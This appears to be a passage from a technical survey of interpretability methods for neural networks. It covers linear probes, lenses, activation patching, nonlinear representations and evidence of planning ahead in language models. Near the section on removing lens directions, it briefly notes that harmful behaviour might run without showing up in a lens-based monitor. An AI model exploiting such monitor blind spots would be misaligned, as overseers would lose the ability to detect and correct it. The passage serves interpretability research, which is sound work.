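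The researchers then removed sets of features during a run and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features that were on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The shared features were chosen partly for their effect on the output, so a larger effect is expected, but removing the 16 features with the highest sensitivity alone flipped only about 5%. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap was smaller, with 12% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

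Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of answers, so the probe reads something the model uses. But these flips are not a switch from lying to honesty. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

A second truth probe gave a more ambiguous result. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout perfectly identified whether statements were true, but pushing the hidden state slightly along the readout's direction did not consistently change the model's answers. The test could only have detected an increase in truthful answers, because the model gave none in this setting without the pushes. The pushes were also at most 8.6% of the length of a typical hidden state, so the result does not rule out an effect from larger ones.

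Readable directions steer some models more reliably than others. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent membership in a larger category, such as Paris being part of France. To test whether these directions could steer a model, they subtracted the direction for France from the hidden states of "Paris", added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. For animals and other organisms, the directions identified the right category in 90% of cases in Llama 3.2 3B and 80% in Qwen3 14B. Steering succeeded in 65% of cases in Llama but only 12% in Qwen.

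Sakata and colleagues also fitted directions on one domain, such as places, and tested them on another, such as people. Decoding accuracy often held up, but steering success fell sharply. Some clues about category membership therefore seem to be common to many domains, while the directions that control the answer are more specific. The choice of direction does matter for steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, random pushes of the same size worked in 0.14% of cases, compared with 56% for the fitted directions.

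### Counting objects in images

The mismatch seen so far between directions within a hidden state also occurs between positions and layers. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count one to ten objects in simple images. The model divides an image into patches and treats each one as a position. An extra position, the CLS token, collects information from the patches, and the model computes its answer from that token's final hidden state.

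One study compared linear probes for the number of objects in an image with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into the same layer and position of another. For example, one image might contain objects A and B and the other only A. Copying A's hidden state between the runs should make no difference if it describes only A, because A is in both images.

| Position | Layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of patching |
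|---|---|---|---|
| Object patch | Middle | Low but rising | Can change the answer to the other image's count |
| Object patch | Final | Above 90% | None |
| CLS token | Middle | Rises above 90% | None |
| CLS token | Final | High | Changes the answer to the other image's count |

In the middle layers, copying A's hidden state from the image with two objects into the image with one made the model answer "two". A's patch must therefore have carried some information about the rest of the image, even though a probe recovered the count poorly from it. In the final layers, the count was easy to read from the object patches, but little or no attention remained to carry it to the CLS token.

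The information in the middle layers was probably imprecise. When Huang and Chang removed two of three objects and then patched in the remaining one from the full image, the answer rose from one to two but never to three. A rough signal that there are more objects elsewhere could raise a count by one but help little with a probe that has to choose among ten exact counts. The patching test therefore needed less precision than the probe, which may explain part of the mismatch for object patches.

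An intervention that has no effect can be hard to interpret. In the middle layers, the CLS token's hidden state already contained the count, but replacing that state had no effect. The object patches still carried the original information, and later layers may have written it into the CLS token again. The intervention could therefore fail even if the model normally uses the count already in the CLS token. Changing the CLS token and the object patches together would be a stronger test.

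### Swapping an unspoken step

The Jacobian lens, which finds directions by their average effect on present and later outputs, allows a more specific intervention. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of two words' lens directions in a hidden state and left the rest of the state unchanged. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it answered "8". After they exchanged the amounts for "spider" and "ant" at all positions, it answered "6".

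On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that matched the new intermediate step in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step worked at layers about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answers did. This is good evidence that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. It also counts against the possibility that the swap changed the answer directly, which could happen if the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8".

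The researchers also tested whether the readable part of a concept affects the answer more than the rest. They represented each intermediate concept by the average hidden state over prompts that implied it, minus the average over all concepts. They split this vector into a readable part, which was a sum of 25 lens directions, and a remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder, even though the readable part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the vector's variance. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the readable part at its normal values for the rest of the run, so most of the remainder's effect came through the readable part.

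In a second test, Gurnee and colleagues controlled for the size of the change by scaling all swaps to the same magnitude. The model had to choose an item from a category such as sports and then name it. Swapping the readable part brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

Gurnee and colleagues replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in sentences about its properties. These swaps failed more often when the lens had shown the original concept only weakly. For countries, 42 of 48 swaps produced the right new answer, but none did for number words. The model may process small numbers in some other way, or represent them in directions that don't match the lens directions for those words.

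### One readable fact, four tasks

Whether a network uses a readable fact can depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on short passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four. They then swapped it for "French" at the tokens of the question.

| Task | Without the swap | After the swap |
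|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Detected | Detected |

Over eight passages, the answers to the first two kinds of question changed to fit the swapped-in language on almost every trial, while answers in the other two tasks were largely unaffected. A monitor that detected "Spanish" in the hidden state would have identified the language correctly every time, but in half the tasks it would have been wrong to conclude that the model was using that information to answer. In those tasks, the model may have taken the language directly from the passage, where the researchers had not made the swap. If so, it still did not depend on the readable word at the question, but it might have depended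 on the same word elsewhere.

The role of a concept can also change with depth. In another experiment, sentences hinted at a concept such as France without naming it. Removing the lens direction for "France" in layers 38 to 54% of the way through the network hardly affected the model's ability to name the country. But when the model was told to name a different country, the same removal made it about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake. At 75 to 92% of depth, removing the direction made "France" less likely under both instructions. The model thus seems to use the concept in the earlier layers to avoid the word when told to, and in the later layers to produce it.

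### What variance can and cannot settle

The results on birth years and two-step questions may seem to conflict because "variance" means different things in them. In Llama-2, directions with little variance had no effect. Emneby and colleagues measured how much hidden states differ from one input to another along a direction, and for their probe without a penalty, this was less than a millionth of the variance along the model's strongest component. In the Claude models, a component with a small share of the variance had most of the effect. Here, Gurnee and colleagues measured what share of one concept's vector the lens directions could reproduce. A component with 10% of a vector's squared length still has about a third of its length, so it is much stronger than the Llama-2 directions.

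There would be no contradiction even if both had measured the same thing. For small changes, the effect of a swap is approximately

$$\text{change in output} = \text{change in coordinate} \times \text{sensitivity of the output}.$$

Variance measures how much a coordinate typically changes, but not how sensitive the output is to that change. Regression without a penalty favours weak directions regardless of the output's sensitivity to them, as happens when a readout recovers functions from a reservoir's weakest modes. The Jacobian lens selects directions by the output's average sensitivity to them, so it is more likely to find directions that affect the output.

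High variance is no better as a guide to what the network uses. In Llama-2, the strongest component had a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the best ridge probe's direction, yet that probe gave the component little weight. Choosing the ridge penalty to maximise variance would have made it too large, and only the interventions identified the right range.

### States the network never visits

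An intervention can mislead if it creates a hidden state that the network would never produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such states are hard to avoid when patching individual coordinates. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it lies $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. With enough patches, the same problem occurs for any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural states in practice with three common methods, including distributed alignment search and patching along a mean difference.

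This does no harm to a claim about the output if later layers ignore the unnatural part of the change. The danger is that it activates a part of the network that normally stays inactive. For example, suppose a hidden state contains two signs, $u$ and $v$, that are always equal on real inputs, and the network computes the score

$$v - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v - u - 1).$$

On every real input the ReLU term is zero, so the score is $v$. If both signs are +1 and we replace $u$ with −1, the ReLU term becomes 1 and the score changes from +1 to −1, as it would if the network normally used $u$.

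Copying values from real runs, as Emneby and colleagues did for birth years, keeps each coordinate within its natural range, but the combination can still be unnatural, as in both the example and the disc. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem with an extra training objective that keeps altered states close to natural ones. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter language model, the objective did not reduce the intervention's accuracy.

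A simpler precaution is to measure how unusual each altered state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average state relative to the natural variation in each direction. By default, it flags states at a distance above 2, and it treats a flagged state as a likely source of false results if the patch also had a sizeable effect. But a fixed threshold of 2 is far too strict for large vectors. The average squared distance of natural states equals the number of dimensions in which they vary, so when hidden states vary in 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary one lies at a distance of about 64.

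## Computation that a linear readout misses

Readouts can also miss quantities that a network computes and uses. When a lens doesn't show a quantity, the hidden state may not contain it. The hidden state may also encode it in a form that no weighted sum can recover, as with the product of two signs. Or the quantity may be linearly decodable, but along a direction that matches no vocabulary token, so a lens can't output it.

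### Three tests

| Why a lens shows nothing | Fitted linear probe | Nonlinear decoder that suits the code |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity is absent | Fails | Fails |
| The code is nonlinear | Fails | Succeeds |
| The code is linear but outside the lens's vocabulary | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A linear probe is the easiest test. If it beats the usual baselines where the lens fails, the quantity is linearly decodable but has no matching token in the lens's vocabulary. If the probe also fails, and the cause is not noise or a strong regularization penalty, a nonlinear decoder can be tried next. A powerful decoder may compute the quantity itself, so it is more convincing to rewrite the hidden state according to the supposed code and check whether the output changes to match.

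Absence is the hardest of the three to establish, because an untried decoder might still succeed where the others failed. Sometimes the architecture can establish it. For example, in a model that reads from left to right, a hidden state cannot contain a random token that comes later in the text. Behaviour can also rule absence out. If a network has to answer from a single state, correct answers prove that the state contains the information.

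### Codes that depend on magnitude

One kind of nonlinear code writes several values along the same direction at different scales. Take three independent, evenly balanced signs $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a state with the single entry

$$x = a + 0.1\,b + 0.01\,c.$$

If $x = 0.91$, its sign shows that $a = +1$. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.09, so $b = -1$, and adding 0.1 leaves 0.01, so $c = +1$. The state determines all three signs, but their capacities are 0.990, 0.0099 and 0.0001, which add up to the limit of 1 for a single variable. A larger weight can recover a function in a reservoir's weak modes, but not $b$, because it would amplify $a$ by the same factor.

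Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code like this in gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU updates its state by the rule

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is new content, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the gates $z_t$, between 0 and 1, set how much of the new content enters. The networks read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then had to repeat them. The state after the last symbol was the only link between reading and repeating. Networks with 48 to 1,024 units repeated 95 to 100% of the sequences without error, so that state must have contained nearly all of them.

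The researchers tested three possible codes by using each to replace symbols in the state. Two are linear: one gives each position in the sequence its own subspace, and the other gives a subspace to each pair of neighbouring symbols. In the third, the scale code, a symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, and its magnitude depends on its position. The table gives the share of replacements after which the network produced the intended sequence.

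| Units | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Scale code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the 64-unit networks, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. The output layer picked the symbol with the largest scale. The network then received that symbol as its next input and removed it from the state, which left the next symbol as the largest. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. In the largest networks, different gates closed sharply at different times, which left a separate entry for each position. The scale-based replacement worked there too, perhaps because it can imitate a sequence of closing gates closely enough.

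Some nonlinear probes also failed on the small networks. Neither a linear probe nor an MLP could recover the sequence when it had to read all the symbols at once, and a recurrent decoder failed when it did not receive its own previous answers as input. A decoder that did receive them succeeded, and a probe designed for the scale code reached 98% accuracy. A large enough MLP could in principle carry out the same subtractions layer by layer, so the result applies only to the probes the researchers trained.

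The capacity limit may explain why small networks avoid a linear code, but it doesn't rule one out. Nine independent symbols from an alphabet of 30 correspond to $9 \times 29 = 261$ uncorrelated targets, so a linear readout of 64 units can recover at most a quarter of their variance on average. Separate subspaces for each position became reliable between 256 and 512 units, which is about where a readout has enough units to recover all the variance. However, a readout can rank the right symbol first without recovering all the variance, and networks of the same small size learned linear codes when they were trained without their own outputs as input.

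It is not known whether language models use scale codes. These codes suit information that a network needs in a fixed order, but a transformer can look up earlier positions through attention instead. Layer normalisation would not prevent scale codes, since dividing the whole state by one number preserves relative scales. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large models face similar pressure, because they have far more features than dimensions. This GRU is the only example of such a code in the survey by Lee and colleagues.

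### Circles and curves in current models

Most of the nonlinear codes that Lee and colleagues list for language models are circles or spirals. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months on circles. GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent numbers on a spiral when adding two-digit numbers, and Llama 3 70B represents the periodic table on a spiral.

Whether a circle defeats a linear readout depends on the target. Number the days from 0 to 6 and place day $d$ at the point $(\cos(2\pi d/7),\ \sin(2\pi d/7))$. If all days are equally common, the best linear readout of the number $d$ recovers only 66% of its variance, because days 6 and 0 are neighbours on the circle but lie at opposite ends of the scale. Naming the day is easy, however. Give each day $k$ the linear score

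$$\cos(2\pi k/7)\,h_1 + \sin(2\pi k/7)\,h_2 = \cos(2\pi(d-k)/7),$$

which is highest for the correct day. Such circles are counterexamples to the idea that each concept has a single direction. They do not show that linear probes will miss the concept.

A probe can also succeed and give the wrong impression of how a model represents a quantity. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model must track the number of characters in the current line, although it receives only tokens. A linear probe recovered this count after the first layer with an $R^2$ of 0.985. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, that would still leave a typical error of about five characters, enough to misjudge whether a short word fits.

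The researchers averaged the hidden states for each count. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Replacing the count within those six dimensions changed where the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. The model therefore uses this subspace, and the single direction from the regression describes only part of it.

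A curve has two advantages over a straight line. First, it can keep 150 counts clearly apart using vectors of similar length. On a straight line, the largest count would need a very long vector, and normalisation would compress the differences. Second, a curve lets an attention head compare the count with the line width. The head computes attention by multiplying transformed vectors from two positions. If the count and the width each lay on a straight line, this product would grow with both and have no peak where they match. With curves, the head can rotate one onto the other with a small offset, so that the product peaks when the line of text is nearly full.

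Several heads with different offsets together compute the number of characters remaining. Late in the network, that number and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary in three dimensions could predict line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. A linear readout can therefore recover the decision that the curved code leads to.

T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* describes similar features in open models. Each feature's activity rises and then falls as the position in the line increases. If positions are evenly distributed and the rise and fall are symmetrical across their range, a linear regression on one feature would recover nothing about position, although a weighted sum of many features could recover it well.

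### A count without number words

The line-breaking task also shows what a lens can miss. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three tasks on short passages with a fixed line width. They looked for numbers among the Jacobian lens's top three tokens, then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. The table shows one passage.

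| Task | Positions where the lens shows numbers | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks at about the right column | Same break |
| State the line's length | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | More than 20 | F | S |

Results were similar across eleven passages. The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, but number words appeared and affected its behaviour only when a question required the count. The first-letter task produced the most number words even though the model never had to output a number.

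Since the model breaks lines correctly, it must have some estimate of the count or of the space remaining. Given the 2025 results, the most likely explanation is that the count is linearly decodable but outside the lens's vocabulary. Those results come from a different model, though, so a probe on Sonnet 4.5 during the continuation task would be a better test. Depth could matter too. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the count forms in the first two layers, and the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in early layers. The network might finish using the count before number words become readable, in which case swapping them would be too late to have an effect.

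The 2026 study ran this kind of test on four other properties: programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation. For each one, the researchers fitted a probe and removed the part that the 25 strongest lens directions could express. Past-tense sentences moved the tense probe's output by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed low in the lens's ranking, so the lens missed a property that was linearly decodable.

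The opposite also happened. When the prompt told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens, but the probe for Python code hardly moved because it responded to the actual text.

Some concepts are outside the vocabulary only because their names take several tokens. The researchers therefore built a "template lens" for about 12,700 whole words. For each word $w$, they collected passages that stop just before it would appear, and averaged the final hidden states to get $\mu_w$. The word's direction is then

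$$(\Gamma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Gamma$ are the mean and covariance over all the passages. These are ridge regression weights up to scale, so the method amounts to fitting a probe for every word. On 126 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the Jacobian lens did much worse when the word for that step had more tokens, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Exchanging its directions for "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But because it is fitted to predict upcoming words, the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

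Much of what the lens misses has no obvious name. At most about 15% of a sparse autoencoder's features pointed strongly towards a few lens tokens, excluding features that merely promote the next token. Features outside the lens included one for the variable in a loop that counts down and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation.

### Removing the ten strongest lens directions

To test how much Sonnet 4.5 depends on the readable part, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every position over a band of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, so that the removal would affect intermediate content more than the output. Light, medium and heavy versions of the removal covered different ranges of layers.

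On two-step factual questions, accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero under the heavy version. Five of the fourteen tasks in a broader test barely changed even then:

- multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark
- extracting an answer from a passage
- classifying sentiment
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical
- finding the odd one out

Scores on seven other tasks fell well below those of an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model: two-step questions, trivia, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, translation, summarising and writing sonnets. The remaining two tasks used the same mathematics problems, and the model coped much better when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Written steps can apparently replace some of the intermediate results that the removed directions would have carried.

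The researchers distinguish automatic processing, which survives the removal, from flexible reasoning, which does not. Some results fit this distinction less neatly. Multiple-choice questions and trivia both require factual knowledge, but only performance on trivia fell, possibly because a multiple-choice question supplies the answer and the model only has to recognise it. Small errors could also build up over many tokens in translations, summaries and sonnets, but that can't explain the losses on trivia or two-step questions, whose answers are short.

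Much useful computation evidently doesn't need these ten directions. On ordinary text, too, removing them disturbed most next-token predictions far less than it disturbed two-step reasoning. Where predictions did change, the text usually remained fluent but lost a specific inference about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist associated with a species name.

However, the experiment doesn't measure what percentage of the computation is outside the readable part. About 25 lens directions are active at a typical middle-layer position, so removing ten leaves some readable content in place, and the experiment doesn't change the layers outside the band. The tasks the model can still do may depend on what was left.

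A computation that survives the removal may still be recoverable by a linear readout. Sentiment classification was among the unaffected tasks, and sentiment is one of the properties that linear probes recover most reliably. For anyone monitoring a model, the practical risk is that harmful behaviour might run without appearing in the lens if training had reinforced it enough, as the 2026 study warns. A probe might still detect it, but only if someone knew what to look for and had labelled examples.

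### The linear representation hypothesis

Many interpretability methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in their hidden states. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses, and the small GRUs are a counterexample to it. The weak form covers only some features, and Lee and colleagues point out that it is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the feature offered as a counterexample is not one of them.

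*Why Linear Interpretability Works* argues that the transformer architecture makes linear codes necessary. The unembedding is linear, and so is the step in which an attention head copies content from one position to another. The paper calls a feature communicable if it occurs in several contexts and some fixed weights $w$ recover its value from the hidden state in all of them. Two hidden states with the same readout value can then differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$, so this readout extracts information along the same single direction in every context.

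This proof is correct, but its definition of a communicable feature includes linear decodability. The proof shows what follows if a linear step reads a feature, but not how many of a network's features any linear step reads.

A second argument is that a vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions, so the tokens' directions have to overlap. The paper argues that the efficient solution is to build them from shared parts, such as a direction for "country" that contributes to the score of every country's name. If so, a token's hidden state should point in a similar direction to the hidden states of texts that imply it. The paper tested this in Llama 3 8B by comparing words such as "France" with descriptions that did not name them. In 86 to 98% of attention heads, depending on the kind of concept, the word matched descriptions of its own class better than those of other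 classes.

The paper also tested a two-layer transformer trained to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the linear unembedding. The MLP answered about 95% of new problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In some runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle anyway, and in those runs the probe succeeded too. So a transformer can work well with a code that a linear probe can't read, as long as the component that receives the code is nonlinear.

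Ordinary transformers contain many parts that can use information a linear readout misses. An MLP can use the product of two signs before any linear readout can recover it, and attention scores can compare two curves, as they do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The code must be linear for the next token at the last layer and for content that an attention head copies without further processing. Elsewhere, a nonlinear code can persist until some layer converts it.

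Even a network with a linear output layer has to make only its current output linearly readable. In the GRUs that Csordás and colleagues studied, which had such a layer, the next symbol dominated the state at each step and the output layer could read it, while the remaining symbols were stored in a form that linear probes could not decode.

Experiments support linear codes more than the theory alone would suggest. Lee and colleagues list linear findings for the Othello board, sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective, and places and dates, in models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 70B. But the formal results they review apply only to the last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear codes in the middle layers. In the studies they list, nonlinear codes turned up most often at the last layer. They treat this mismatch as an open problem.

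Training data may help determine which facts a linear map can recover. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study that searched GPT-J and OLMo 7B for linear maps from a subject's hidden state to that of a related object. Such maps existed for pairs that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. The architecture is the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference.

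The number of linear findings is also weak evidence about the share of features that are linear. Lee and colleagues counted 447 papers in 2025 that mentioned the linear representation hypothesis by name, compared with 11 in 2023. Many of them assume the hypothesis to justify using linear tools, which are bad at finding nonlinear features. Csordás and colleagues turned to a scale code only after two linear explanations had failed. Their network was clearly solving its task from a single state, so that state had to contain the information they hadn't found. A failed probe is seldom such clear evidence in a language model, because the information may be at another position.

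## Reading the past and the future from one position

The hidden state at one step of a sequence can contain information about both earlier and later inputs. A memory curve plots how well a linear readout recovers the input $k$ steps back, against $k$, and a forecasting curve does the same for the input $k$ steps ahead. In a language model, the forecasting target is usually a token that the model itself later generates.

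### Memory and forecasting curves

For a recurrent network with inputs $z_t$, let $C(k)$ be the memory capacity at lag $k$, where the readout's target is $z_{t-k}$. When $k$ is negative, the target is an input that has not arrived yet. If the inputs are independent, $C(k)$ is zero for every negative $k$, because past inputs carry no information about future ones. Most reservoir theory assumes independent inputs and therefore covers only memory. Marzen (2017), in *The difference between memory and prediction in linear recurrent networks*, studied correlated inputs, for which a network can both remember past inputs and predict future ones.

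Take the one-unit network $x_t = a x_{t-1} + z_t$ again, and suppose that inputs $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $0.9^k$. Marzen's results then give a forecasting curve of

$$C(-k) = 0.81^k\,\frac{1-a^2}{1-0.81\,a^2}, \qquad k \ge 1.$$

| $a$ | Sum over present and past inputs | Capacity for the next input | Sum over all future inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 0.81 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 0.76 | 4.0 |
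| 0.9 | 11.9 | 0.45 | 2.4 |
| 0.99 | 17.8 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

At $a = 0$, the state is the present input. For this kind of signal, the present input contains everything a linear forecast can use, so mixing in older inputs makes the forecast worse. As $a$ approaches 1, the state becomes an average over a long stretch of the past. It correlates slightly with many old inputs, and their capacities add up to nearly 19, the limit that Gonon and colleagues proved for one unit with these correlations. However, a linear readout of this state recovers almost nothing about the next input.

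The best value of $a$ for forecasting depends on the signal. For an input that mixed slowly and quickly fading correlations, Marzen found that forecasting was best at an $a$ of about 0.8, while memory kept increasing as $a$ approached 1. Adding units to a linear network can keep raising its memory, but the signal limits its forecasting. No linear network can do better than the Wiener filter, the best linear forecast from the entire past. For the mixed input, this limit was 1.652 summed over all future steps, and a single well-chosen unit reached about 1.65.

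In special cases, a state is equally good for recovering past inputs and predicting future ones. If the state is the present input alone, the two curves are mirror images, because the correlation between two inputs is the same in both directions. For a sine wave of known frequency, two numbers determine the whole signal, so if the past can be recovered perfectly from the state, the future can be predicted perfectly too.

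### Stored values at earlier positions

A recurrent network cannot recover information its state has lost, but a transformer can recover information missing from the hidden state at one position by using attention to earlier positions. Attention computes key and value vectors from the hidden state at each position, and the model keeps them while it processes the rest of the text. At a later position, attention compares a query vector with these keys and retrieves a mixture of the values. The memory curve at one position therefore measures what has already been retrieved there, and a low score does not show that the model has lost the information.

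In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, let them write the second, and trained linear probes to predict the second line's rhyming word. The probes did well at the last word of the first line and at the line break, but much worse at positions within the second line. These scores alone would suggest that the models lose information about the rhyme as soon as they start writing.

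Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, traced how Qwen-3 models retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line of a couplet. They used transcoders, separate networks that rewrite the output of an MLP as a sum of a few interpretable features. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line ending become active and direct attention to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyme sound forward. On couplets that the models had originally rhymed correctly, reversing these features reduced rhyming accuracy to below 20% in every model above 0.6 billion parameters.

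Modern recurrent language models are closer to reservoirs, since they pass a compressed state from one position to the next. Paulo and colleagues changed this state in RWKV once, just before the model replied, and the model wrote a whole story in French. A memory curve for a recurrent model should use everything the model passes forward, because the residual stream at one position may contain only the part used for the current token.

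### Prediction without a plan

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tokens at least two positions ahead could be predicted from a single hidden state of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At some layers, the predictions matched the model's later output more than 48% of the time.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two ways a transformer could come to hold information about later tokens. In pre-caching, it computes something that does not help with the next token but will help later. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help with the next token also happen to be useful for later ones. The study compared ordinary models with models trained myopically, so that errors on later tokens could not change the computation at earlier positions. Myopic training does not reward pre-caching, so any information about later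 tokens in a myopic model's states is a by-product of predicting the next one. Transformers learned pre-caching on a synthetic task. On natural language, the breadcrumbs hypothesis explained the results better, especially in smaller models, but pre-caching became more important as models grew.

Later text can also be easy to predict for reasons unrelated to any plan. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6, ... A probe could predict many tokens ahead, even though the model only has to add 2 each time.

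A model can anticipate words that it will never produce. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang et al., 2026) applied the logit lens to PersonaPlex, which listens and speaks at the same time. As a user asked about the "pros and cons" of energy sources, the lens decoded "pro" from the middle layers after "their" and "cons" after "and". The model was silent throughout, so these were predictions of the user's words. When the user interrupted the model, its middle layers took about 0.6 seconds to switch from its own speech to the user's.

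A text-only predictor is the baseline for telling a possible plan from predictable text. It is trained on the same examples as the probe to predict the same later token, but from the text so far instead of the hidden states. It should be about as powerful as the probe, because the text determines the hidden state, and an unlimited predictor could always match the probe by running the model itself. If the probe does no better than this baseline, its success shows only that the text is predictable, but if it does better, the network has already computed something that helps predict the later token.

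Ma and Rui used a very simple baseline that used only how common each token is. At eight tokens ahead, their probes did no better than this baseline on ordinary text, but far better on couplets, where the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break. However, word frequencies are a weak baseline for couplets. The first line already shows which sounds the rhyme can have, so a predictor with a rhyming dictionary would also do well.

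Even when a probe beats a good baseline, the model may not use the information the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen trained small nonlinear probes to predict which of four animals a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. For Llama-3-8B, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect) at all layers but the first. They then replaced the last position's hidden states at every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model tested, the story switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The readable information at the last position therefore had little effect, though the models may have chosen the animal early and stored the choice at other positions.

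Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for a plan. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular word or concept more than one token later, which they call forward planning. That representation must also cause the model to write words that lead up to that word or concept, which they call backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin at the word "Texas" could meet the first condition but would probably fail the second, since "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

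### Swapping the planned rhyme

The best-known evidence for both conditions comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

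The researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green". The model then wrote a different line that led up to "green" as its last word. The swap worked only at the line break. If the model had been choosing each word as it came, a change there would not have produced such a line.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises how often the result held in a random sample of 25 poems. Adding the feature for a new word made the line end with that word in 70% of cases, but Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems. Either their method missed some features, or the model doesn't always plan.

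Later studies intervened at the line break in open models.

| Model | Rhyme readable at the line break | Effect of changing the state there |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | New rhyme in up to 63% of lines |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost none |
| Four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | No sign found | New rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change |

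The first two rows come from Ma and Rui, who replaced the hidden state at one layer with the state from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the last word of the first line stopped working at around layer 30, just as replacing the state at the line break began to work. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the line break. In the other two large models, only the last word mattered at every layer. Ma and Rui's probes had detected a copy of the rhyme at the line break that these models did not need. The 63% estimate comes from five pairs of prompts and has a 95% interval of 48 to 78%. It counts only the endings of lines, so it demonstrates forward planning but not backward planning.

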